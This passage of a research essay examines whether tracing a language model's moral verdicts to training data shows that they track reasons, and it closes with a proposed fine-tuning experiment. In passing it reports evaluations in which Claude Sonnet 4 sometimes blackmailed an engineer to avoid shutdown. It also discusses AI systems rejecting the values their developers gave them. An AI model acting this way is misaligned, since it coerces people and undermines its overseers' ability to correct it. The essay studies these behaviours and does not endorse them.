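Rewriting training data would be more useful to a debunker than deleting it. Deletion shows whether the verdict depends on certain texts, but the credence calculation requires an estimate of how often the model would condemn the gas if it were harmless. Rewriting would come closer to measuring that. Researchers could change the veterinary reports so that the pigs fall asleep peacefully, retrain the model and ask the same question again. If the model still condemned the gas, that would suggest a high rate of false positives. Nobody can run this experiment on evolution or a person's upbringing. It still relies on the moral assumption that the gas would be acceptable if it caused no distress. Someone who objects to all slaughter would see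 nothing wrong with a model that condemned the gas in both cases.

### Values that models inherit from people

When a model's judgment is traced to a human text, we can also ask where the text's author got the view. Dale and Saad examine how evolutionary debunking bears on which values to give AI systems. They cite the philosopher François Jaquet's argument that our tendency to favor humans over other animals comes from tribal instincts and is therefore unjustified. If Jaquet is right, a model that approved of the gas because its training texts took human superiority for granted would have inherited an off-track judgment.

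Training a model on wiser people's responses to such arguments wouldn't easily solve the problem. Experts disagree about debunking, their answers are often imprecise, and Dale and Saad doubt that there are enough suitable answers to train a large model. In the extreme case that evolution debunks all human values, every document about right and wrong would be unreliable, and tracing a verdict to one document instead of another wouldn't make it more or less credible.

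Dale and Saad also consider an AI system that applies debunking arguments to itself. It might reject its values because it would know that people had chosen them, often by methods that don't track the truth, much as some people reject a strict religious upbringing. Hiding this information could backfire, because the system might infer that its developers feared its values would change. Users can reason similarly about filtered data. If a developer had removed every defense of the gas from the training set, the model's condemnation would be weak evidence even if each remaining document were accurate. An attribution method that scores only the remaining documents would not reveal the removal.

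They think AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a mistaken change in a powerful system could be catastrophic, while overseers may be able to correct a system that wrongly keeps its values.

### What would count as vindication

A source can also support what a model says. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) regard current models' statements about their own internal states, such as being in pain, as unreliable because the models may be imitating human writing or giving answers that human raters reward. To get more reliable statements, they propose training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, such as how accurately they can answer questions on a given topic, and then asking about pain or consciousness.

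Attribution could then count for or against the resulting self-reports. If a report came largely from introspection training that contained nothing about pain or consciousness, Perez and Long would treat this as evidence in its favor. If science-fiction stories about AI influenced the report too much, it would lose its value as evidence. The shutdown reply that Grosse's team studied would do badly on this test, because the most influential texts for their largest model were mostly science fiction.

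The favorable result would be encouraging because training had rewarded correct answers and that data contained no statements about pain for the model to copy. But it wouldn't be conclusive, because introspection questions address the model as "you" and expect a reply about itself, so they might get high attribution scores for teaching it the form of a self-report. Li and Zhao's team found a similar problem when a text about recycling paper ranked first for a reply about insider trading.

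The corresponding trace for a moral verdict would lead to texts whose authors were responding to the features that make the act right or wrong. A report on the gas would qualify if its author had watched the pigs and would have written something different had they stayed calm. The verdict would also have to depend on the reported observations, so that rewriting them changed f but rewriting the style did not. Finally, no off-track source could be enough to produce the verdict by itself. If a slogan would have led the model to condemn even a harmless gas, good reports among the sources would not make the condemnation more trustworthy.

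Expert authorship alone doesn't meet these conditions. A veterinarian's expertise covers whether the pigs suffer, but not how much their suffering matters. Ethicists study that question but disagree. Suppose half of the ethicists in the training data condemn the gas and half defend it, and the model condemns it because websites copied the critics' essays more often. Experts wrote every source in the trace, but the model would have condemned the gas even if the defenders were right. The two rates in the credence calculation are then equal, so the model's verdict shouldn't change the reader's credence.

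Expert sources can still make a verdict more credible if the experts are reliable and the model either follows them because they are reliable or passes on their consensus. A user can trust such a verdict much as people trust a textbook, though this wouldn't mean that the model understood the reasons for it. The philosopher Roger Crisp, whom Kahane quotes, sets a stricter standard, under which a moral intuition isn't justified if a person accepts it purely on external authority.

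Well-argued sources seem more promising, but a model can learn an essay's conclusion without its argument. To test for this, researchers could replace the essay's premises with irrelevant ones, keep its conclusion and retrain the model. If f stayed the same, the quality of the original argument did not affect the verdict. If f fell, the argument mattered during training, although the model might now produce the verdict in some other way. In either case, the user can read the essay and judge its argument directly. A user who finds the argument convincing has a reason to condemn the gas that holds even if the trace is wrong.

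## The case that a known source says nothing about reason-tracking

A model tracks reasons if its verdict depends on the features that make an act right or wrong. On one view, no information about training data can settle whether a model does this. Write the verdict as f(x, θ), where x is the case described in the prompt and θ is the model's parameters, which training produces from the data. Attribution estimates how f would change for a fixed x if the data had been different, while a test for reason-tracking keeps θ fixed and measures how f changes with x. Even a complete list of the influences on a model's verdict about one case doesn't include its verdict about another.

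### Two models and one essay

Suppose two models train on an essay arguing that it is wrong to gas pigs with a certain gas because it distresses them. Let P be 1 if a question concerns gassing pigs and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the animals are distressed and 0 otherwise. Both models compute

f = −0.30 + aP + sS

and both have a = s = 0 before they train on the essay. One model learns the essay's conclusion, which raises a to 1.40. The other learns its principle, which raises s to 1.40.

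| Question | f in the model that learned the conclusion | f in the model that learned the principle |
|---|---|---|
| A gas that distresses pigs | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| The same question, after retraining without the essay | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| A gas that puts pigs to sleep without distress | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| A gas that distresses hens | −0.30 | 1.10 |

Removing the essay lowers the original verdict by 1.40 in both models. A perfect attribution method would therefore give the essay the same score in both, and retraining without the essay would confirm that score. But only one model's verdict depends on whether the animals are distressed.

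The essay alone can't determine which lesson a model learns, because pigs, gas and distress always occur together in it. Gradient descent from a = s = 0 would raise both to 0.70, and the verdict on the painless gas would be 0.40. Other texts would have to separate these elements, such as a report that approves of a painless method for pigs or one that condemns cruelty to hens.

The essay's influence on the question about hens also distinguishes the models, since it is zero in one and 1.40 in the other. But computing it means changing the case, and asking both models about hens would give the same information with far less work.

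Sources can also differ while behavior stays the same. The five ratings used to explain influence functions had a mean of 0.70, as would five ratings of exactly 0.70. A model fitted to either set has the same parameter and behaves identically in every test, even though the dissenter's 0.2 had a large influence in the original set and no rating has any in the uniform set.

### What caused a belief and what sustains it

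The argument resembles the usual objection to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of its origin. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) connects the fallacy with Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a belief) and the context of justification (what supports it).

Critics reply that origins are often relevant. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* asks what could determine a belief's reliability if not its causes. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move we can't evaluate, we trust it because we understand the code that searches through possible continuations. This is a good reason to care about causes, but the relevant cause is the search Deep Blue runs when it picks the move. How its programmers came to write the code matters much less. The example therefore supports studying what a model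 computes now at least as much as studying its training data.

Philosophers make a similar distinction in the debate about evolution and morality. According to Levy and Levy's *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, Andreas Mogensen argued in 2015 that evolution supplies only "ultimate" explanations of moral beliefs, and that these can't debunk the beliefs. On his view, only "proximate" explanations matter, roughly those that describe the psychological processes behind people's current beliefs.

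The separation between ultimate and proximate explanations is unusually clear in a language model. When the model answers without searching the web or a database, it uses only the prompt and its parameters, and it can't go back to check a training document. Attribution would then belong with the ultimate explanations, and research on the components inside a model that change its moral answers, like that of Liga's team, with the proximate ones.

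A belief's origins can still support it. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments that start from the best explanation of why a belief exists and conclude that it is probably true. Such an argument could give a user grounds to trust a chatbot's verdict, for example if the verdict came from reliable expert sources, but it wouldn't show that the verdict tracks reasons.

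### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating the moral competence of language models. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explains its main distinction in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence in this sense is close to reason-tracking.

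Haas and colleagues call one obstacle to testing for competence the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a model that imitates the surface form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments. The model that learned only the essay's conclusion could be a facsimile in both senses. It might also have learned to add "because it distresses them" to every answer about gassing pigs, including its answer about the painless gas.

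One test the roadmap proposes for exposing such a model uses cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports an example in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child would be the son's genetic half-sibling, which sounds like incest, although no relatives have sex. A model that objects only on grounds of incest is probably matching patterns.

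Other tests change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent model's judgment should change with the party but not with the day. Evaluators should also vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Finally, they can ask a model to switch between ethical frameworks, such as medical ethics and military rules of engagement.

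None of these tests requires tracing a verdict to its source. But a single unusual case proves little, since a model might approve of the sperm donation merely because it tends to approve of fertility treatment. The example also became less useful once it was published, because later models may have been trained on text about it.

Results from behavioral tests are mixed so far. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) cite a study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Their own results are more favorable. They asked models to write criteria for grading an analysis of a moral dilemma, then compared these with criteria written by philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' criteria. However, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters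 covered 81.2 to 86.2 percent, so the test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. A model can also list distress as a consideration without letting it affect the verdict.

Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a test that comes closer to measuring reason-tracking. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, in which the feature that mattered became steadily stronger. They had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a version more often as the feature gets stronger. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent, compared with 10 percent for a model that had only been pretrained. In the pig example, the versions could range from no distress to several minutes of severe distress.

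### Why matching verdicts are weak evidence

Most evaluations are less demanding. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and 52 of them scored the models' judgments against a reference such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Such a benchmark would give the same score to the two models that read the essay if the animals were distressed in every question about gassing pigs and in no other question.

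Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the test cases already identify the morally relevant features. They compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1 percent. A question that includes the pigs' distress at the gas doesn't test whether the model would notice that distress in a long technical report on a slaughterhouse.

Asking for reasons helps only if those reasons produced the verdict. About half the papers asked for justifications, and 39 percent assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications. Snoswell and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. A mismatch with the reference verdicts is therefore only weak evidence of incompetence.

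*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, September 2026) shows that models can match people's moral judgments while attributing different motives. The study used a story about a doctor who bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague finds out and either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had already rated the colleague's moral character and motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher told five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer as people of various ages and backgrounds, and collected 1,600 sets of ratings from each model.

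The models mostly agreed with people about which choices reflected well on the colleague. Across the four versions of the story, the correlation between average character ratings was 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller group and 0.75 to 0.94 for the larger one. The motives they attributed to the colleague were different. The table shows how much average ratings changed when the colleague reported the fraud instead of staying silent, using the smaller group:

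| Rating of the colleague | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility towards the other doctor | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated a whistleblower as more dutiful and somewhat more hostile, but no more helpful. Every model rated the whistleblower's wish to help as stronger. People who suspected hostility also tended to give lower character ratings, and this association was weaker in four of the five models.

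A correlation over four averages can easily be high. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave almost the same character rating to a colleague who stayed silent as to one who went to the newspaper (4.09 and 4.08), yet its correlation was 0.92. The differences also call for caution, because Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis and it covers only one story. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort the associations between motives and character.

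The study shows that similar verdicts can accompany very different interpretations of a case. The researchers found this by asking more questions, without any information about the training data. They suggest that training data might explain the difference, but so might post-training, the prompts or the way models use rating scales. The study does not show that the models track reasons worse than people do, because the motives are those of a character in the story, not the models' own, and people may be wrong to suspect hostility.

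### Whether a model can correct its sources

The independence view would be more plausible if models could improve on what they read, because a verdict learned from poor texts might then still respond to the right features. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) asks when this is possible. Truths about many subjects are systematic, meaning that they are consistent and some can be inferred from others. In an example Queloz borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid contains a single x. If the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, we can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column, even if nobody has said so. A model could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in its training data and to reject a false text that conflicts with many others.

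Moral truths may not fit together in this way. Value pluralists hold that several basic values, such as honesty and kindness, can conflict and can't be measured in a common unit. There may then be a real reason to tell a friend the truth and a real reason not to, so a conflict between two moral claims need not mean that one is false. Queloz concludes that, to the extent that pluralists are right, a model can't use consistency to repair its moral training data. How much of morality the model covers then depends entirely on what the dataset covers. This is true even of Kaleido, a model trained to list the conflicting values in a situation.

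The question about the pigs has a part of each kind. A false claim that the gas is painless would conflict with reports about how pigs breathe and behave, so a model could learn to discount it. There may be no such check on how much their distress matters compared with cheap meat. If so, we can learn more from the sources about how the model weighs distress than about whether it has the facts right.

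This is a reason not to dismiss origins altogether, but it doesn't refute the independence argument. A model that learned from its data to give distress too little weight could still change its verdict whenever the distress changed, but by too little. Utilitarians would also reject the premise, because they think a single value, wellbeing, can settle such conflicts.

### Passing a test from memory

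A stronger reply is that a model can pass behavioral tests by recalling similar cases. Suppose it condemns the distressing gas and accepts the painless one. It may be responding to the distress, or it may have been trained on an article that discussed both gases and reached the same verdicts. Of the 69 papers Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Haas and colleagues want cases that models haven't seen, but nobody can tell whether a case is new without knowing something about the training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also refers directly to that data in its definition of the facsimile problem.

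Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a model that tracks reasons gets both gases right 90 percent of the time. A model that relies on recall gets both right 85 percent of the time if its training data contained similar cases, and 25 percent if it did not and the model had to guess both answers. If we start out thinking the two kinds of model equally likely, getting both right raises the probability of reason-tracking to only 51 percent if similar cases were in the data, but to 78 percent if they were not. Attribution could help to decide which figure applies.

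The claim that knowing the source of a model's moral judgment tells us nothing about whether the judgment tracks reasons is false, at least as a claim about evidence, because two things can vary independently in principle and still be evidence about each other. For example, a perfect exam score is weaker evidence that a student understands the subject if the student had the answer key beforehand, even though some students with the key do understand it.

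Knowing the training data can also suggest where a model will fail. Lazar reports that models' preferences seemed more coherent for the kinds of statements that their alignment training covered, though his team hasn't yet tested the explanation. If that pattern holds, good results on the kinds of moral questions covered in training would be a poor guide to how a model handles other kinds, and someone would need to know what the training covered to tell them apart.

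The concession is limited, though, because the trace only affects how much weight a test result deserves. Without the test, finding the article about both gases wouldn't show whether the model responds to distress. Defenders of the independence view can also make recall less likely by generating new cases for each evaluation, as some researchers already do. Cases written by a language model may still resemble the texts it learned from, so generating new ones reduces the need to check the training data but doesn't remove it.

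Attribution is also better at finding a similar case than at ruling one out. If a search returns the article about the two gases, anyone who reads it can see that the test was too easy. But a search that returns nothing similar may have missed the article, because influence scores are sensitive to word order and most searches cover only part of a pretraining corpus.

Finally, a model can track reasons by recalling similar cases, just as a good judge chooses precedents that resemble the new case in the ways that matter. A model might condemn gassing hens because it was trained on texts about gassing pigs, and an attribution method would correctly identify those texts as the source. The model would be tracking reasons if it made the connection because both animals are distressed, but not if it did so because both texts mention gas and slaughter. The list of sources could be the same in either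 case.

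## Where the views part and what tests could decide

Attribution researchers have already tried to tell whether a model's arithmetic answers are remembered or come from a learned principle. This is easier to study in arithmetic than in moral judgment, because everybody agrees on the answers and the procedures for reaching them.

### Does influence separate recall from a learned procedure?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared how two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answer factual questions and solve simple math problems. Each model answered 40 questions of each kind. The math problems were two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines through two points, and linear equations. The researchers used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, or about 2.5 billion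 tokens, for their influence on each full reply, including the steps of the working. Then they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Math problems | 7.4% | 0% |

The search for math answers used a loose standard, counting a problem as answered even if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. The sample did include such steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but in documents that ranked lower.

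Many of the documents that did rank high showed a procedure. For the slope problems, text or code explaining how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Influence also carried over from one problem to another, since a page that explains slopes helps with any pair of points. When the researchers compared the 5 million scores for one question with those for another, they found clear positive correlations between many problems of the same type. They found almost none between most factual questions, because a page about Mount Everest doesn't help a model answer when a library opened.

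These results suggest that influence can reveal something about how a model reached an answer. One result from the larger model fits less well, because the top-ranked documents held a greater share of the total positive influence for math than for facts, although a general procedure should draw on a broader set of texts. As a possible explanation, Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it. They scored only a sample of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuned models generated the replies.

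Shared format could produce some of the correlations. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. After correcting for noise, they found that the cosine between gradients was about 0.4 for different tasks in similar formats and about 0 for the same task in very different formats. They tested plain gradient similarity on question-and-answer examples, so their result doesn't refute the study by Ruis and colleagues, which applied EK-FAC to pretraining documents. Ruis and colleagues had also tried control questions that looked like the math problems but required no reasoning, and they mostly found no correlation. They still attribute part of the pattern to the formatting of the steps.

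The factual half of the contrast is less clear than the table suggests. In the Wikipedia model of Sindlinger and colleagues, most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one part of that fact. If those rankings are right, the absence of an answer from the top-ranked sentences does not prove that the model used a procedure. The opposite error is also possible, because the sources of a general rule can look like memorized examples of one word. In their grammar results, among high-ranking sentences with the right reflexive or question pattern, fewer than 3 percent on average used a different word from the test sentence, such as another pronoun.

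### Would moral questions show the same contrast?

The closest evidence comes from Matlin and colleagues' study of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. It uses four benchmarks, one each for social reasoning, social knowledge, scientific reasoning and scientific knowledge. For example, 10,000 questions about everyday situations test social reasoning, and 3,077 questions from the social sciences test social knowledge. The project page from Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the sources of social and scientific reasoning don't differ in the same way as those of social and scientific knowledge, which suggests that the subject isn't all that matters. Answer format is unlikely to explain this, because all four benchmarks are multiple choice.

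According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), social reasoning in this study includes everyday moral choices, which is some reason to expect a similar contrast for moral questions. But Matlin and colleagues found the scores of single documents too noisy, so they summed them over regions of the corpus. Their method can show which kinds of text support social reasoning, but not whether a text contributed a verdict or a principle. Other work on the sources of reasoning, such as *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), covers only math and code.

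Searching the top documents for the answer to a moral question would reveal little, because a word like "wrong" occurs in texts on every subject. Correlating the documents' influence across questions is more promising. If a model learned that distress matters, documents that strengthen its verdict on gassing pigs should also strengthen its verdict on leaving dogs in hot cars. If it learned only a conclusion about pigs and gas, the documents' influence should extend to a question about a painless gas for pigs but not to the one about dogs. The questions would need varied formats, because Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a shared "Yes or No" ending could produce a correlation by itself.

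### Does a document's effect come from its reasons or its wording?

Brazilek and Dunn's June 2026 study of animal-welfare writing tested wording directly. For each of ten linguistic features, they used 100 pairs of passages, one with the feature and one without, each about 140 characters long. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B separately on each set of 100 passages and measured its preference for the pro-animal answer in their 50 pairs of answers with matching vocabulary.

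Seven features moved the model towards the animals' side, compared with passages that lacked them: certainty, moral vocabulary, emotion words, evaluative claims, narrative, severe harm and a sense of immediacy. Hedging and concrete sensory description moved it the other way. First-person perspective had no significant effect. (The abstract counts eight significant features, but it lists nine, which is also the number in the conclusion.) These are some of the preference scores, which started at 0.774 before fine-tuning:

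| Feature | Trained on passages with it | Trained on passages without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.688 | 0.496 | +0.192 |
| Emotion words | 0.656 | 0.485 | +0.171 |
| Concrete description | 0.679 | 0.742 | −0.063 |
| Hedging | 0.663 | 0.805 | −0.142 |

Most of the scores are below 0.774, so passages that expressed certainty weakened the preference less than the alternative did, but they didn't strengthen it. Passages with moral vocabulary strengthened it to 0.891, those with evaluative claims to 0.863, and those with severe harm to 0.829. Passages that express certainty and passages without hedges are much the same kind of writing, yet one set led to a score of 0.688 and the other to 0.805, so the sets must differ in something other than the named feature. On the larger Mistral-7B, nine features had effects in the same direction, but only six were significant.

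Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, whereas text that describes a scene teaches the model about the scene. If so, a description of pigs gasping for air as they are gassed might affect the model's verdict less than a sentence that calls the gas cruel, even though only the description gives the reason for calling it cruel.

Other explanations fit the data. A sensible person also gives less weight to "the animals may suffer" than to "the animals suffer", and more weight to severe harm than to mild harm. The ten features did not include whether the passage gave a reason. The test may also have rewarded style. The pro-animal answers tended to use more declarative sentences and fewer concessions than the other answers, so a model that had only picked up a declarative style would have scored higher.

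Attribution couldn't settle the matter. Brazilek and Dunn first scored their documents with MAGIC, which had worked well for the Wikipedia edits. As they increased the data from 100 to 1,000 pairs, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They explain that passages differing in one feature have nearly identical gradients, so the effect of the random training order outweighs the difference. The same would probably happen with two documents that differ only in whether they give a reason.

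### Does training on reasons carry further than training on verdicts?

Anthropic has the most striking evidence that it does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used three tests that tempt a model to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different datasets:

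| Fine-tuning data | Rate of unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant resists | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it resists and reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The assistant behaved well in every example in the second and third rows. The researchers generated the third row's replies with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. These replies discussed the ethics of the situation more often. The reasoning appeared in the visible reply because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking.

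The advice data resemble the tests least, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only comments on it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the tests, and the advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader audit of its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the advice taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers.

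But the experiments changed more than the reasons. The extra instructions also told the model to respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the replies may have expressed different values as well as more reasoning. The final rewriting step, which brought the advice closer to Anthropic's constitution, could have changed the advice's conclusions and thoroughness as well as its reasons. No dataset gave reasons without a decision or paired a decision with a bad reason.

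The tests also measured only whether the model did something unethical. A model that had learned to deliberate aloud and then decline would score well even if its refusal didn't depend on what makes blackmail wrong. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) calls a similar possibility "moral ventriloquism", in which alignment training teaches a model how mature moral reasoning sounds without teaching it to reason. It reports that models explained their choices at the same stage of moral development whether a dilemma was about harm, property or loyalty. This finding covers only the explanations, and a model that explains every choice in the same style could still give verdicts that depend on the case.

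Broad carry-over also doesn't prove that a model has learned the reasons behind a value. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026), researchers trained models on preference data for one value at a time, covering 15 values. The models also began to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones. The contrasting values are hard to explain if the models had learned the reason for the original one.

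Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied something closer to moral verdicts. They trained three small models to judge whether a chatbot's reply was morally acceptable. One such reply recommended laundry detergent as toothpaste. With verdicts alone, the models were right 15 to 50 percent of the time. With added steps about the action, its consequences and the moral values involved, they were right 69 to 77 percent of the time. But guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33 percent of the time, so some of the verdict-only models had failed at the task and are a poor baseline. The paper's notation also treats the steps as an input to the model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from having learned from reasons and how much from having them available during the test.

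### An experiment with four versions of each document

None of these studies varies the verdict and the reason independently. The following experiment, a new proposal, would do so.

Researchers would invent several hundred methods of stunning farm animals, so that no pretraining document could contain a verdict on them. They would write four versions of a document about each method, with the same length and tone:

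| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict with reason | It is wrong to stun pigs with velorane. The pigs gasp and struggle until they pass out. |
| Verdict alone | It is wrong to stun pigs with velorane. The gas arrives in blue steel cylinders. |
| Reason alone | Some farms stun pigs with velorane. The pigs gasp and struggle until they pass out. |
| Neither | Some farms stun pigs with velorane. The gas arrives in blue steel cylinders. |

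Half of the methods would distress the animals and half would leave them calm. The documents with verdicts would call the distressing methods wrong and the others acceptable. This balance would let researchers distinguish moral learning from a general shift towards answering "wrong", and the effect of distress from the effect of mentioning pigs and gas.

The researchers would fine-tune an open model, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, on each version with five random seeds, for 20 runs in all. Paulo and colleagues retrained a model of this size 12 times for each condition, so the cost is manageable. The models would then judge methods that appeared in none of the documents. The main result would be the gap g, the average f for new methods that distress the animals minus the average f for those that don't. Combining a reason with a verdict adds

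(g with both − g with verdict alone) − (g with reason alone − g with neither)

If the four gaps were 1.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the result would be (1.5 − 0.4) − (0.5 − 0.4) = 1.0, which would mean that the model had learned something from the combination that it did not learn from either part alone.

A second test would return to the methods in the documents. The prompt would either leave out the animals' reaction or say that a new version of the method keeps them calm. Tracking reasons and copying assertions lead to different predictions:

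| Training documents | If the model tracks reasons | If the model copies assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with reason | The gap on new methods widens. The model stops calling velorane wrong once the pigs are calm. | The gap stays the same. The model still calls velorane wrong when the pigs are calm. |
| Verdict alone | The gap stays the same, because the documents don't say what makes a method wrong. | The results are the same as for verdict with reason. |
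| Reason alone | The model condemns velorane when the prompt leaves out the pigs' reaction, although no document did. | The verdict on velorane doesn't change. |
| Neither | No change | No change |

A model might also widen the gap by linking the word "gasp" with "wrong". The new cases should therefore describe distress in other words, and some of the painless ones should include an irrelevant gasp, such as a worker gasping at the cold. The test should also control for emotional tone. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding emotion to a case could reverse up to 20 percent of yes-or-no moral judgments, with larger effects in less capable models.

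The researchers should also ask whether each method is unwise or in bad taste. In eight models, Liga and colleagues removed the internal direction that distinguishes moral judgments from other kinds, and this weakened the moral verdicts by only a few percent. Training might therefore change every kind of disapproval at once. The models' own explanations would not count as evidence. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the reasons that people and models give for the same judgments, and it also treats stated reasons as descriptions, not causes.

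The main practical difficulty is choosing the reason. If a model already fully condemned distress, the gap could not widen much, and Brazilek and Dunn's models preferred the pro-animal answer in 48 of 50 pairs before any fine-tuning. A model that gave distress no weight would learn nothing from the reason alone. Pilot tests would have to find a kind of distress to which the model already gives some weight, perhaps one that lasts only a few seconds.

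Rewriting documents is also more likely to have a visible effect than deleting them. Luo and colleagues selected 2.5 percent of a fine-tuning set for its influence on whether models decline unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects in all four models. Rewriting the replies raised or lowered how often the models declined, as intended, and worked better than rewriting random examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, deleting 10 percent of the documents didn't make a model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often.

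### Which results would change which view

If the gap widened after training on verdicts with reasons but not after training on verdicts alone, this would strengthen the view that documents are a source of moral judgments, because their content would have changed how the model handled new cases. It would also count against the view that a judgment's sources provide no evidence about whether the model tracks reasons. Even if two models gave the same verdict on velorane, someone who knew only which documents each had trained on could predict which one would change its verdict when the pigs were calm.

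If the reasons in the sources made no difference to the model's judgments, a debunker would have a stronger case, because the model would condemn velorane even when it caused no distress. The result would also support the independence view, because knowing that the sources contained good reasons would not have helped predict the model's behavior.

To test the preference-label view, the researchers could give all the models the same preference training and measure the gap again. If the gap between the four versions disappeared, the labels would matter more to the final verdict than the documents. Existing evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution survived later reinforcement learning. But *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that post-training eroded compassionate values that a model had acquired from earlier documents.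 The damage depended on the post-training data, though a model fine-tuned on general instructions outscored one fine-tuned on programming on only two dimensions of a moral reasoning test.

The experiment could also test influence scores if the researchers computed them for all four versions before looking at the gaps. If the total scores predicted which version widened the gap most, that would weaken the sceptics' case. If documents with and without reasons received the same scores but had different effects, the sceptics would be right about the most important comparison here. Training on a random tenth of the documents would test the view that judgments come from whole datasets. If a tenth widened the gap almost as much as the full set did, it would be wrong to call any single document the source.

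Finding no differences would be harder to interpret. Several hundred short documents may be too few to teach a principle, and fine-tuning may work differently from pretraining. The researchers should first check that the models learned the verdicts in the documents, because testing a model that hadn't learned them couldn't reveal whether models copy such verdicts or understand them.
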